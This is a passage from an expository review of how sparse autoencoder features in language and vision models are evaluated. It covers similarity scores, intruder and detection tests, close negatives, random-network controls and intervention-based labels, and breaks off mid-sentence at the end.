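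Using neuron embeddings instead of the whole internal vector reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters aren't necessarily more accurate, because a few large weights can dominate the embedding and make examples look alike. Foote's evidence that the clusters contained fewer errors is informal.

### Measuring similarity without a label

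Some measures ask only whether the examples are alike. The MonoSemanticity score, which "Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models" introduces for images, is an average similarity that gives more weight to pairs of images that both activate the unit strongly. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

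$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. The researchers can't have calculated the score that way, because a feature that is inactive on most images would then always score close to 0, and some of their features score 1.00. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) also describes the score as a weighted mean.

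A unit that is equally active on all images gets a score equal to the average similarity of the whole collection, so a score is hard to interpret without that baseline. CLIP's original neurons average 0.01 when the image model is DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is a smaller version of CLIP, and in both cases their scores hardly differ from one another. A neuron has some value on every image, so after rescaling even ordinary images get substantial weight, and the score stays near the baseline however similar the neuron's strongest images are. Sparse features avoid this because they are zero on most images. The highest average score for any SAE was 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.63 with the smaller CLIP.

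Very high scores can also mislead. A feature that is active on only two copies of the same photograph would score 1.00 with any image model. In the study, the same SAEs had a best feature scoring 1.00 whether the image model was DINOv2 or CLIP, which is what duplicates would produce.

To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, from a pool of 71 people. The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1. When they differed by more than 0.8, agreement was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix. The study deliberately included many pairs with large differences, whereas two random features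 from these SAEs would typically differ by about 0.2, where agreement was around 70%.

The choice of image model matters too. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity of two images is 0.52 according to CLIP but 0.07 according to DINOv3, and that CLIP consistently gives higher MonoSemanticity scores. They propose comparing images by which sparse features are active on them. If $B_n$ is the set of features active on image $n$, the similarity of two images is

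$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|},$$

and a feature's score is the average over pairs of images that activate it. One feature that responds to both islands and musical instruments scores 0.12, and another that responds to animals, textures, boats and food scores 0.05. The MonoSemanticity score is about 0.3 for both and ranks the second one higher. But the new measure can penalize a feature for a general property such as redness, since red things may have few other features in common.

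In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several common measures for image SAEs, including the MonoSemanticity score. The measures did not correlate with one another or with an explanation-based score that the researchers had checked in a user study.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. In their main test, a person or language model sees five short texts and has to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The intruder activates some other feature, and its tokens are highlighted at random so that the highlighting doesn't give it away. Guessing would be right 20% of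 the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for the small model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84, although it tended to find features somewhat harder to interpret.

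A feature with a high score can still have more than one meaning. Suppose a feature has two unrelated meanings that are equally common, and the reader recognizes both. The four activating texts can divide between the two meanings in three ways.

| Division of the four texts | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four have the same meaning | 1/8 | 100% |
| Three have one meaning, one has the other | 1/2 | 50% |
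| Two have each meaning | 3/8 | 100% |

In the second row, two texts look out of place, so the reader has to guess between them. In the third row, only the intruder has no partner. The expected accuracy is 75%, well above the human average. A feature with the 50-to-1 imbalance that Foote describes would score about 96%.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five texts activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength from the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong example among weak ones, it did no better than chance. The strongest examples therefore often share something that the weakest lack, but the weak ones have no equally clear theme.

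A faster test replaces the reader with a small text-embedding model. For a new activating text with embedding $q$, it calculates

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q,e_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q,e_i^-)\right),$$

where $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the embeddings of $N$ activating and $N$ inactive examples. A positive value means that the new text is closer to the activating ones. The test separated activating from inactive texts best when the activations were strong, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose also used it to distinguish texts from different tenths of a feature's activation range. The AUC was close to 0.5 even for tenths that were far apart, except in comparisons with the strongest tenth, where it was between 0.64 and 0.70. They suspect that the embedding model mostly represents the whole text and misses the token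 that activates the feature. This is less of a problem with images when the feature has one activation for the whole image.

### What a low score can mean

A feature with several clear concepts can have a low similarity score. Suppose a feature is equally active on parrots and hockey players, images within each group have a similarity of 0.8, and images from different groups have a similarity of 0. About half of all pairs come from the same group, so the MonoSemanticity score is about 0.4. A feature whose images all have a similarity of 0.4 to one another gets the same score. Clustering would distinguish the two, because only the first feature's images form distinct groups.

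Chanin and colleagues found that training can favor features that mix concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this is routine even in SAEs with the best combination of sparsity and reconstruction. Foote added a penalty for mixed features when training an SAE on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The reconstruction error rose from 0.33 to 0.55, and the share of features active on each input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%.

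Mixing may also be worse in the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's features by their average share of the total activation. They had a language model use a feature's explanation to order three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference is small, and in two of the seven SAE designs the top quarter was not significantly worse.

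A feature with a single concept can also score low because the embedding doesn't capture that concept. The feature that fires at the start of "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume" follows a simple spelling rule, but an embedding of general meaning would place texts about soft drinks, fashion and French people far apart. PRISM might then describe each topic separately and report the feature as polysemantic. The intruder test can still work, because a human reader may notice the shared letters.

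If neither clustering nor a human reader finds a pattern, the activations may be noise. PRISM can't establish this by itself, because it produced five descriptions even for clusters of random sentences. A more direct check is to draw a second set of high-activation examples and see whether they fall into the same groups. Groups based on chance similarities should mostly disappear, while a real but rare meaning should reappear if the second set is large enough to include it.

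## Does the explanation predict where the feature fires?

Researchers can also test a label on new texts. If "transit infrastructure" is right, someone who knows only that phrase should be able to pick out the texts that activate the feature. A second language model, called the judge, usually does this.

### What the judge has to do

In OpenAI's original test for neurons, simulation, the judge reads an explanation and predicts the activation at every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s$ and the real activations $a$:

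$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)(a-\bar a)\big]}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few of the strongest examples and a few random texts. Suppose the judge is testing the label "stop" on the "don't stop" feature and predicts a high activation on every "stop". If none of the random texts contains the word, the correlation will be close to 1, even though the label is too broad. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation as biased toward recall.

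Later tests ask for less than a number at every token.

| Test | Task | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | Recall |
| Detection | Decide which whole texts activate the feature | Recall, and precision if the inactive texts are hard enough |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the right tokens are marked in activating texts | Whether the label identifies the activating token |
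| Generation | Write new texts that fit the label, which researchers then run through the model | Precision |

Detection and fuzzing miss different mistakes in a label. In detection, the judge doesn't have to find the activating token, so a label that gives only the right topic can pass. In fuzzing, a label can pass if it names the right token but leaves out the context that the token needs. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, the label "stop" would still do very well in fuzzing, because every text in the test activates the feature and the correctly marked token is always "stop". Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason.

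Fuzzing also had a problem in EleutherAI's first trial. For each feature, the researchers took 70 activating texts, marked the right tokens in 50 of them and marked random other tokens in the remaining 20. The judge completely failed to recognize the wrongly marked texts. A judge that accepts everything gets 50 of 70 right, or 71%. To avoid rewarding this, EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correctly marked texts accepted and the share of wrongly marked texts rejected. Such a judge then scores only 50%.

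The newer tests are appealing in large part because they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the judge predicted all the activations at once and $18,700 if it predicted them one at a time. The embedding test would cost about $50.

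Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fit particular texts, using 700 texts in total. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the embedding test. But a reader who sees "don't stop" next to the label "stop" may well rate the fit highly, since nothing in that text shows that the label is too broad. Agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that a test catches labels that are too broad.

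SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, reports a detection score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the share of texts for which the judge correctly predicts whether the feature is active. The paper calls this average precision, but it is accuracy, because it counts correct rejections as well as correct acceptances. Small differences in SAEBench scores may mean little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked SAEBench's metrics in several ways, including rerunning them on the same SAE with new random seeds. Two metrics, neither of them the detection score, failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

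### Random negatives and close ones

A detection score depends heavily on the inactive texts. Suppose, with invented counts, that a test of the "don't stop" feature has 100 activating texts, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "can't stop" or "won't stop". A judge that makes no mistakes applies two labels, "stop" and the narrower "stop after don't".

| Texts | Number | Fit "stop" | Fit "stop after don't" |
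|---|---|---|---|
| Activating | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Inactive, chosen at random | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Inactive, but containing "stop" | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Against the random texts, the label "stop" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 99% and an accuracy of 99.5%. The narrower label looks much worse, with a recall of 60% and an accuracy of 80%. Against the close negatives, which contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, the precision and accuracy of "stop" both fall to 50%. The narrower label is now more accurate, because its accuracy is still 80%.

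Even the precision of 99% against random texts is misleading, because half the texts in that test activate the feature. In ordinary text, according to Paulo and colleagues, the share is below 0.01%. Let $\pi$ be the share of all texts that activate the feature, and suppose the label fits a share $r$ of those texts and a share $f$ of the others. Its precision is then

$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

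With $\pi = 0.0001$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, the precision is about 1%, so about 99 out of 100 texts that fit "stop" would not activate the feature. A sample of a hundred random texts is also too small to measure $f$, because a label that fits 3% of inactive texts has about a 5% chance of fitting none of the hundred.

Close negatives are a more efficient test, but someone has to find them. EleutherAI tried using texts that activate a neighboring feature, one with a similar decoder direction. If the feature being tested responds to one kind of legal document, these texts might be other kinds of legal documents. However, neighboring features may fire together, so some of the supposed negatives could also activate the feature being tested. EleutherAI's method did not fully account for this.

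In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and fail to account for polysemanticity. They use similarity to find close negatives. These negatives were more effective at disproving explanations, and they exposed biases in existing methods that weaker tests had missed.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the single-phrase explanation with a structured one made up of components. For the feature that seemed to respond both to buffers and to the letters "buff", one component could describe things that separate or protect, and another could describe the spelling. A new text might then show that one component is wrong without affecting the other, whereas a single phrase would have to be rewritten as a whole.

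Their explainer revises its explanations repeatedly in a tree, so one explanation can lead to several alternatives. Both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved the explanations. However, each component added to a structured explanation lets it fit more texts, which raises recall even if the component is wrong. Random negatives would seldom reveal the mistake, so close negatives are needed to check the new format as well as the old one.

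A failure on a close negative can come from the feature rather than the label. Suppose the label is "requests for help with a crime" and the feature stays inactive on one such request. The label may be too broad, or the feature may have failed to fire on a text that belongs to its concept.

### More texts like the examples

Generation tests have the same ambiguity. EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. The researchers suggest that the model may have written poor texts or that the explanations may have left out necessary context, but an unreliable feature would produce the same result.

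Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using explanations. They call a feature sensitive if it reliably fires on texts that resemble its activating examples. For each feature, they collected ten of its strongest examples and five others, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each example was the activating token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini read the fifteen examples and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these new texts that activated it.

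In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the writer an automatic description of the feature. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They read samples and concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general, which fits the complaint by Ma and colleagues.

In SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found that sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. Before measuring sensitivity, they excluded features with fewer than fifteen examples in 2 million tokens and features that often turned off when their examples were shortened.

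| Features in the dictionary | Average sensitivity | Features excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.85 to 0.87 | 79% |

Features in the larger dictionaries therefore missed about twice as many of the new texts. The trend also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off when a more specific one fires. For example, the feature for American cities stayed off on New York. A larger dictionary has room for more of these specific features.

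The averages cover only the features that passed both filters. Nearly four-fifths of the features in the largest dictionaries failed at least one, because they were too rare or needed more context, and their sensitivity is unknown.

Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was somewhat higher in SAEs with more active features per token. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite when they paraphrased texts for GPT-2 features. The two studies used different models, texts and filters, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

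Some features with high interpretability scores had low sensitivity. In one million-feature SAE, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (only about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. A reader could not have identified these features from their labels.

To check whether bad writing caused the failures, people compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that had activated it. Only one of the failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples, while all 16 texts written for other features seemed unrelated or only weakly related. The comparison is rough because the sample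 of 24 is small, but it makes bad writing an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

The ratings can't show why the feature stayed inactive. It may respond to the concept that people see but miss some instances, or it may follow a narrower rule that people don't notice, such as a particular spelling or a word that has to come first. In both cases, a label based on the concept people see would predict activations that don't occur.

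Sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the feature. The term can cause confusion because this number is the feature's recall if the feature is treated as a detector for the concept, but the explanation's precision if the explanation is treated as a classifier for the feature's activations.

### First letters

For most features, nobody knows the correct explanation, so a high score is hard to check. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, chose a concept with exact boundaries, the first letter of a token. They used 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 168,964 tokens. For each letter in each SAE, they considered the features that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and selected the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall.

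This gave 936 pairings of an SAE with a letter. The feature came close to matching the letter in only 5% of them, and no feature matched a letter exactly. Choosing the feature with the best balance of precision and recall left the share of close matches at 5%.

In 55% of the pairings, the feature fired on nearly all the tokens that start with the letter but also on many others. The median recall was 0.97, and the feature fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter. For a feature with both values, the label would be right for about 36% (0.97/2.7) of the tokens that activate it.

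The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start but not first. The feature for "b", for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Across letters, the features fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features represent roughly "the letter near the start". Even this is only approximate, because the feature for "b" misses many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber".

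The mismatch was easy to miss in an ordinary test. A language model wrote a rule for the "b" feature that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, which the model had not seen. On the whole vocabulary, the rule's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 0.55.

The held-out sample helps explain the difference because it contained equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, as many detection tests do. Suppose a feature fires on 5% of the vocabulary, and a rule fits 94% of those tokens and 8% of the rest. On a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the rule is right 93% of the time. On the whole vocabulary, the formula for $P$ gives a precision of 38%, and F1 is 0.54. Inactive tokens outnumber active ones by 19 to 1 in the vocabulary, so the rule's mistakes on them lower its precision much more than they do in the balanced sample.

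Other broad rules benefited in the same way. On the balanced samples, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, every description the researchers tried, including the rules the language model wrote, had a median F1 between 0.55 and 0.65.

Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring explanations on the whole vocabulary. This works for features that depend on a single token, because the vocabulary is finite. For a feature that depends on a sentence, the possible inputs can't all be listed, so the best substitute is a large sample with natural proportions plus a separate set of close negatives.

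They also tried going from an explanation back to a feature. They collected all the tokens that fit a rule and looked for the feature that best matched them. If the rule described its own feature well, this search should return that feature. It did in 66% of cases when they chose the match by F1, but in only 26% when they chose the smallest feature that covered most of the tokens. In the remaining cases, another feature matched the rule's tokens better.

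The letters are a special case because the researchers started with a human concept and looked for a feature, while an explainer starts with a feature. But when they picked features at random, the language model wrote a rule for 79% of them, and only 26% passed a fairly lenient held-out test.

### Good scores from random networks

An explanation can pass all these tests and still describe something the model never learned. Bricken and colleagues found a "file" feature in a network with shuffled weights, yet the label "file" would predict its activations well.

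In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is. They compared trained Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions of each that had random weights. They trained SAEs on the internal vectors of every version, had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features per SAE, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

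This setup uses a trained SAE on an untrained language model, whereas the control that Paulo and colleagues ran used an SAE with random weights.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The scores fell nearly to chance, so the judge wasn't accepting everything. The result also suggests that the good scores arise because a random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that token. The explanation of such a feature is correct, but it describes a pattern already in the input.

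To see whether the features differed in some other way, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation in the feature's strongest examples that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, because the features kept firing on only one or a few tokens. The fuzzing scores had not shown this difference.

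The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later version makes a narrower claim about the scores. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. They also note that the gap in scores was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues' main results all come from one family of models.

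A good score therefore shows that a description fits the texts that activate a feature and carries over to similar texts. It doesn't show that the model learned the concept in the description. Showing that requires comparing the score with the one a random network would get, preferably for features of similar complexity, since single-token features are easy to explain in any network.

Randomizing part of the SAE gives a similar result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns are constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of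 the variance.

Retraining the SAE can reveal differences that detection scores don't show. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on normal GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy. Detection scores were high in both cases, but the features from the random copy did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. A feature that reappears is less likely to be an accident of SAE training, but only an experiment that changes the feature inside the model can show whether the model uses it.

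## Does the shared content cause the activation, and does it matter to the model?

When a feature's strongest examples share some content, researchers still need to test whether that content makes the feature fire and whether the feature makes the model do something related to it. They test the first by changing the text and measuring the activation, and the second by changing the feature and watching the model's output, and a label can pass either test while failing the other.

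This can happen because a feature's encoder pattern, which determines when the feature fires, need not match its decoder direction, which is what amplifying the feature adds to the model's internal vector. Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The similarity was much lower in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

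Suppose a model has only two dimensions, the first for business competition and the second for war. If a feature has the encoder pattern (1, 0) and the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity between them is 0.8. The feature fires on business competition whether or not the text mentions war, but increasing its activation by 5 adds 4 units of competition and 3 of war. Even if the pattern and the direction were identical, later layers might not use the direction, and then the feature would have no effect.

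### Cue words in ordinary text

Deleting words from an example shows which ones the activation depends on there. Ma, Liang and colleagues instead added words to unrelated text, to test whether features that seem to represent reasoning respond to reasoning itself or to words such as "wait" and "therefore".

They collected 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens, and took a feature's highest activation in each text. They then measured how well the feature separates the two groups with Cohen's $d$,

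$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average activations and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest values became the candidates.

For each candidate, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways to insert them, such as putting three tokens at the beginning or spreading them through the text. They then recalculated $d$, comparing texts with and without the insertions, and kept the largest result. The table gives the range of results for each model across the layers and the two reasoning datasets they tested.

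| Model | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 17–55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 10–28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 23–41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 17–33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 54–57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 44–57% |

The headline range of 45% to 90% covers the first three models and includes features whose activation rose by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Many features responded strongly to a few cue words, but large effects were rare in the Gemma 2 models.

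Features can respond strongly to the insertions and still activate less than they do on real reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 the features reached on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few large values account for much of the average.

### Searching for counterexamples

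Some features did not respond to inserted tokens, so Ma, Liang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the feature. In the main experiments, it classified none of the 248 features it examined as representing reasoning.

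One of these features is active on a text about multiplying 63 by 400 in two steps, first by 4 and then by 100. Gemini concluded that the feature detects language about handling parts separately. Instructions for wrapping plates, curling sections of hair and ironing collars all activated it, but a paraphrase about shortcuts for multiplying large numbers did not.

The counterexamples are good evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a label for this feature, but weaker evidence that no feature represents reasoning. With five attempts of each kind per round, Gemini could try up to fifty times, and a search that long might find counterexamples for most features. Ma, Liang and colleagues report no comparison with features whose explanations are well established. What counts as reasoning is also debatable. The text about plates contains a plan with a series of steps, and some of the paraphrases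 state a solution without the first-person deliberation of the original.

Ma, Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favor cue words. Suppose a reasoning vector is

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Even if the SAE has a feature for every direction, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ lowers each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smallest ones to zero.

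Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and there are 100 other directions. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75. The variation along each of the other directions has a typical size of 0.1, and only about 1% of these values exceed 0.25, the level below which the SAE sets them to zero. On average, the SAE keeps 56% of the cue's squared length and 0.24% of the other variation's.

This calculation assumes that reasoning texts share no direction except the cue's. If texts that check an answer also shared their own direction, the SAE would keep it for the same reason it keeps the one for "wait". The calculation shows how cue features could arise, and the evidence that they do comes from the insertion tests.

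Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model reason for longer, because the model writes "wait" and then continues as it normally would after that word. This could also explain earlier studies they cite, in which amplifying supposed reasoning features had the same effect, so those results don't necessarily show that the features represent reasoning.

They amplified three features themselves, at twice each feature's maximum activation, and found no improvement on two sets of difficult questions. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but some were large. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature, below the 25% expected from guessing. Amplification that strong may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. The features clearly affected the output, but this doesn't show whether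 they represent reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

### What the weights predict

Liu and Deng study what a feature does rather than what activates it, and they use neither example texts nor a language model to explain them. They calculate which output tokens each feature's decoder direction promotes and check whether the top tokens form a coherent group. One feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest", and another promotes "your" in several languages. By this test, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B have a clear output role.

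These shares depend heavily on the thresholds chosen. Liu and Deng use three criteria and set the threshold for each at its median value in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Moving all three thresholds to the stricter 75th percentile lowers the shares to about 10% for Gemma and 7% for Llama. Moving them to the 25th percentile raises the shares to about 50% and 33%. The way the share changes from layer to layer depends much less on the thresholds.

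Researchers checked the predictions by setting a feature's activation to zero at the token where it peaks and measuring the change in the score of the token the feature promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for control features without a coherent group of tokens.

Liu and Deng matched the tested and control features on the length of their decoder directions but, by their description, not on their activations. Activation matters because removing a feature subtracts its activation times its decoder direction. The tested feature was at its peak, while the control only had to be active at the same token. Part of the difference between their effects may therefore come from subtracting a larger amount for the tested feature.

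Features without a clear output role can still affect the model through attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the results determine how much information it takes from each. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would change the queries and keys in the next layer, then simulated a competition for attention among all the features. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of the features gave more than 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation exaggerates the competition because only a few features are active at once in real text. But in at least 93% of pairs, removing these features from real texts changed the head's attention more than removing controls did.

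Liu and Deng object to labels based on examples mainly because using them assumes that every feature has a meaning its contexts reveal. A feature that directs attention might get a label for the subject of the texts where this happens. Such a label leaves out the feature's effect on attention, but it may still predict correctly when the feature fires. Liu and Deng also use the encoder pattern to predict which input tokens activate a feature. They point out that removing the feature can't test this prediction, because removal only shows what the feature does once it is active.

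### Labels from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on activating examples with two kinds of labels based on output. For the first kind, they calculated from the weights which tokens a feature's direction promotes. For the second, they ran the model on 32 random prompts with and without the feature amplified, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. GPT-4o mini then turned each list of tokens into a description.

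Researchers tested whether a label describes a feature's effect by amplifying the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, then showed a judge model three sets of twelve texts, one set per feature, and asked it which set matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. With the best labels, the judge was right about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream but only 45% to 50% of the time for those in MLP layers.

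Labels based on examples predicted activations better, and labels based on output predicted effects better, by margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two approaches improved both predictions. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better for activations, while writing the labels separately and joining them worked better for effects.

An explanation that scores well on tests based on a feature's inputs may score poorly on tests of its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on intervention. Layer depth could be one reason, since features in Llama tend to match input tokens in early layers and output tokens in late ones.

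Labels based on output are also limited because they depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may not work for a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

### Asking a model what it sees

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, had a model describe a feature's effect without using example images. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which each connect an image encoder to a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's direction at every position, and asked the language model what the image showed.

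For comparison, they had the model label each feature from the five images that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. In a third method, they showed the model those images while amplifying the feature. To test a label, they generated new images from the label and compared the feature's activations on these with its activations on random photographs. The table gives the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, where 0.5 is chance.

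| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature amplified | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five strongest images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Five strongest images with the feature amplified | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The labels from the blank image were based only on the feature's effect, yet they predicted what activates it better than chance. Random directions of the same length gave much worse results. So for many of these features, what activates the feature must be related to its effect on the model. But this test and the study's others all measure how well a label fits the images that activate the feature, so they don't show which method best describes the feature's effect.

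Ferrando and colleagues also argue that amplification avoids a bias in labels based on examples. The images that most strongly activated one feature led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When the feature was amplified with the blank image, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries. The label probably mentioned a bird because birds are common in pictures of branches.

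To see how often this happens, they examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active areas. For InternVL3, 125 of the labels based on highlighted images described an animal where the blank-image label described a background. Amplifying the feature while showing the images reduced the number only to 117. When the researchers hid the inactive areas instead of highlighting the active ones, 19 labels had this problem, even without amplification. The two groups of 300 may not contain the same features, but hiding the inactive areas seems to help far more than amplification.

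### Removing features for names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes five stages for studying a feature: state in advance what would count as evidence, extract features, test them by intervention, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and evaluate them in their intended use. Munigety tried this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The measure of success is

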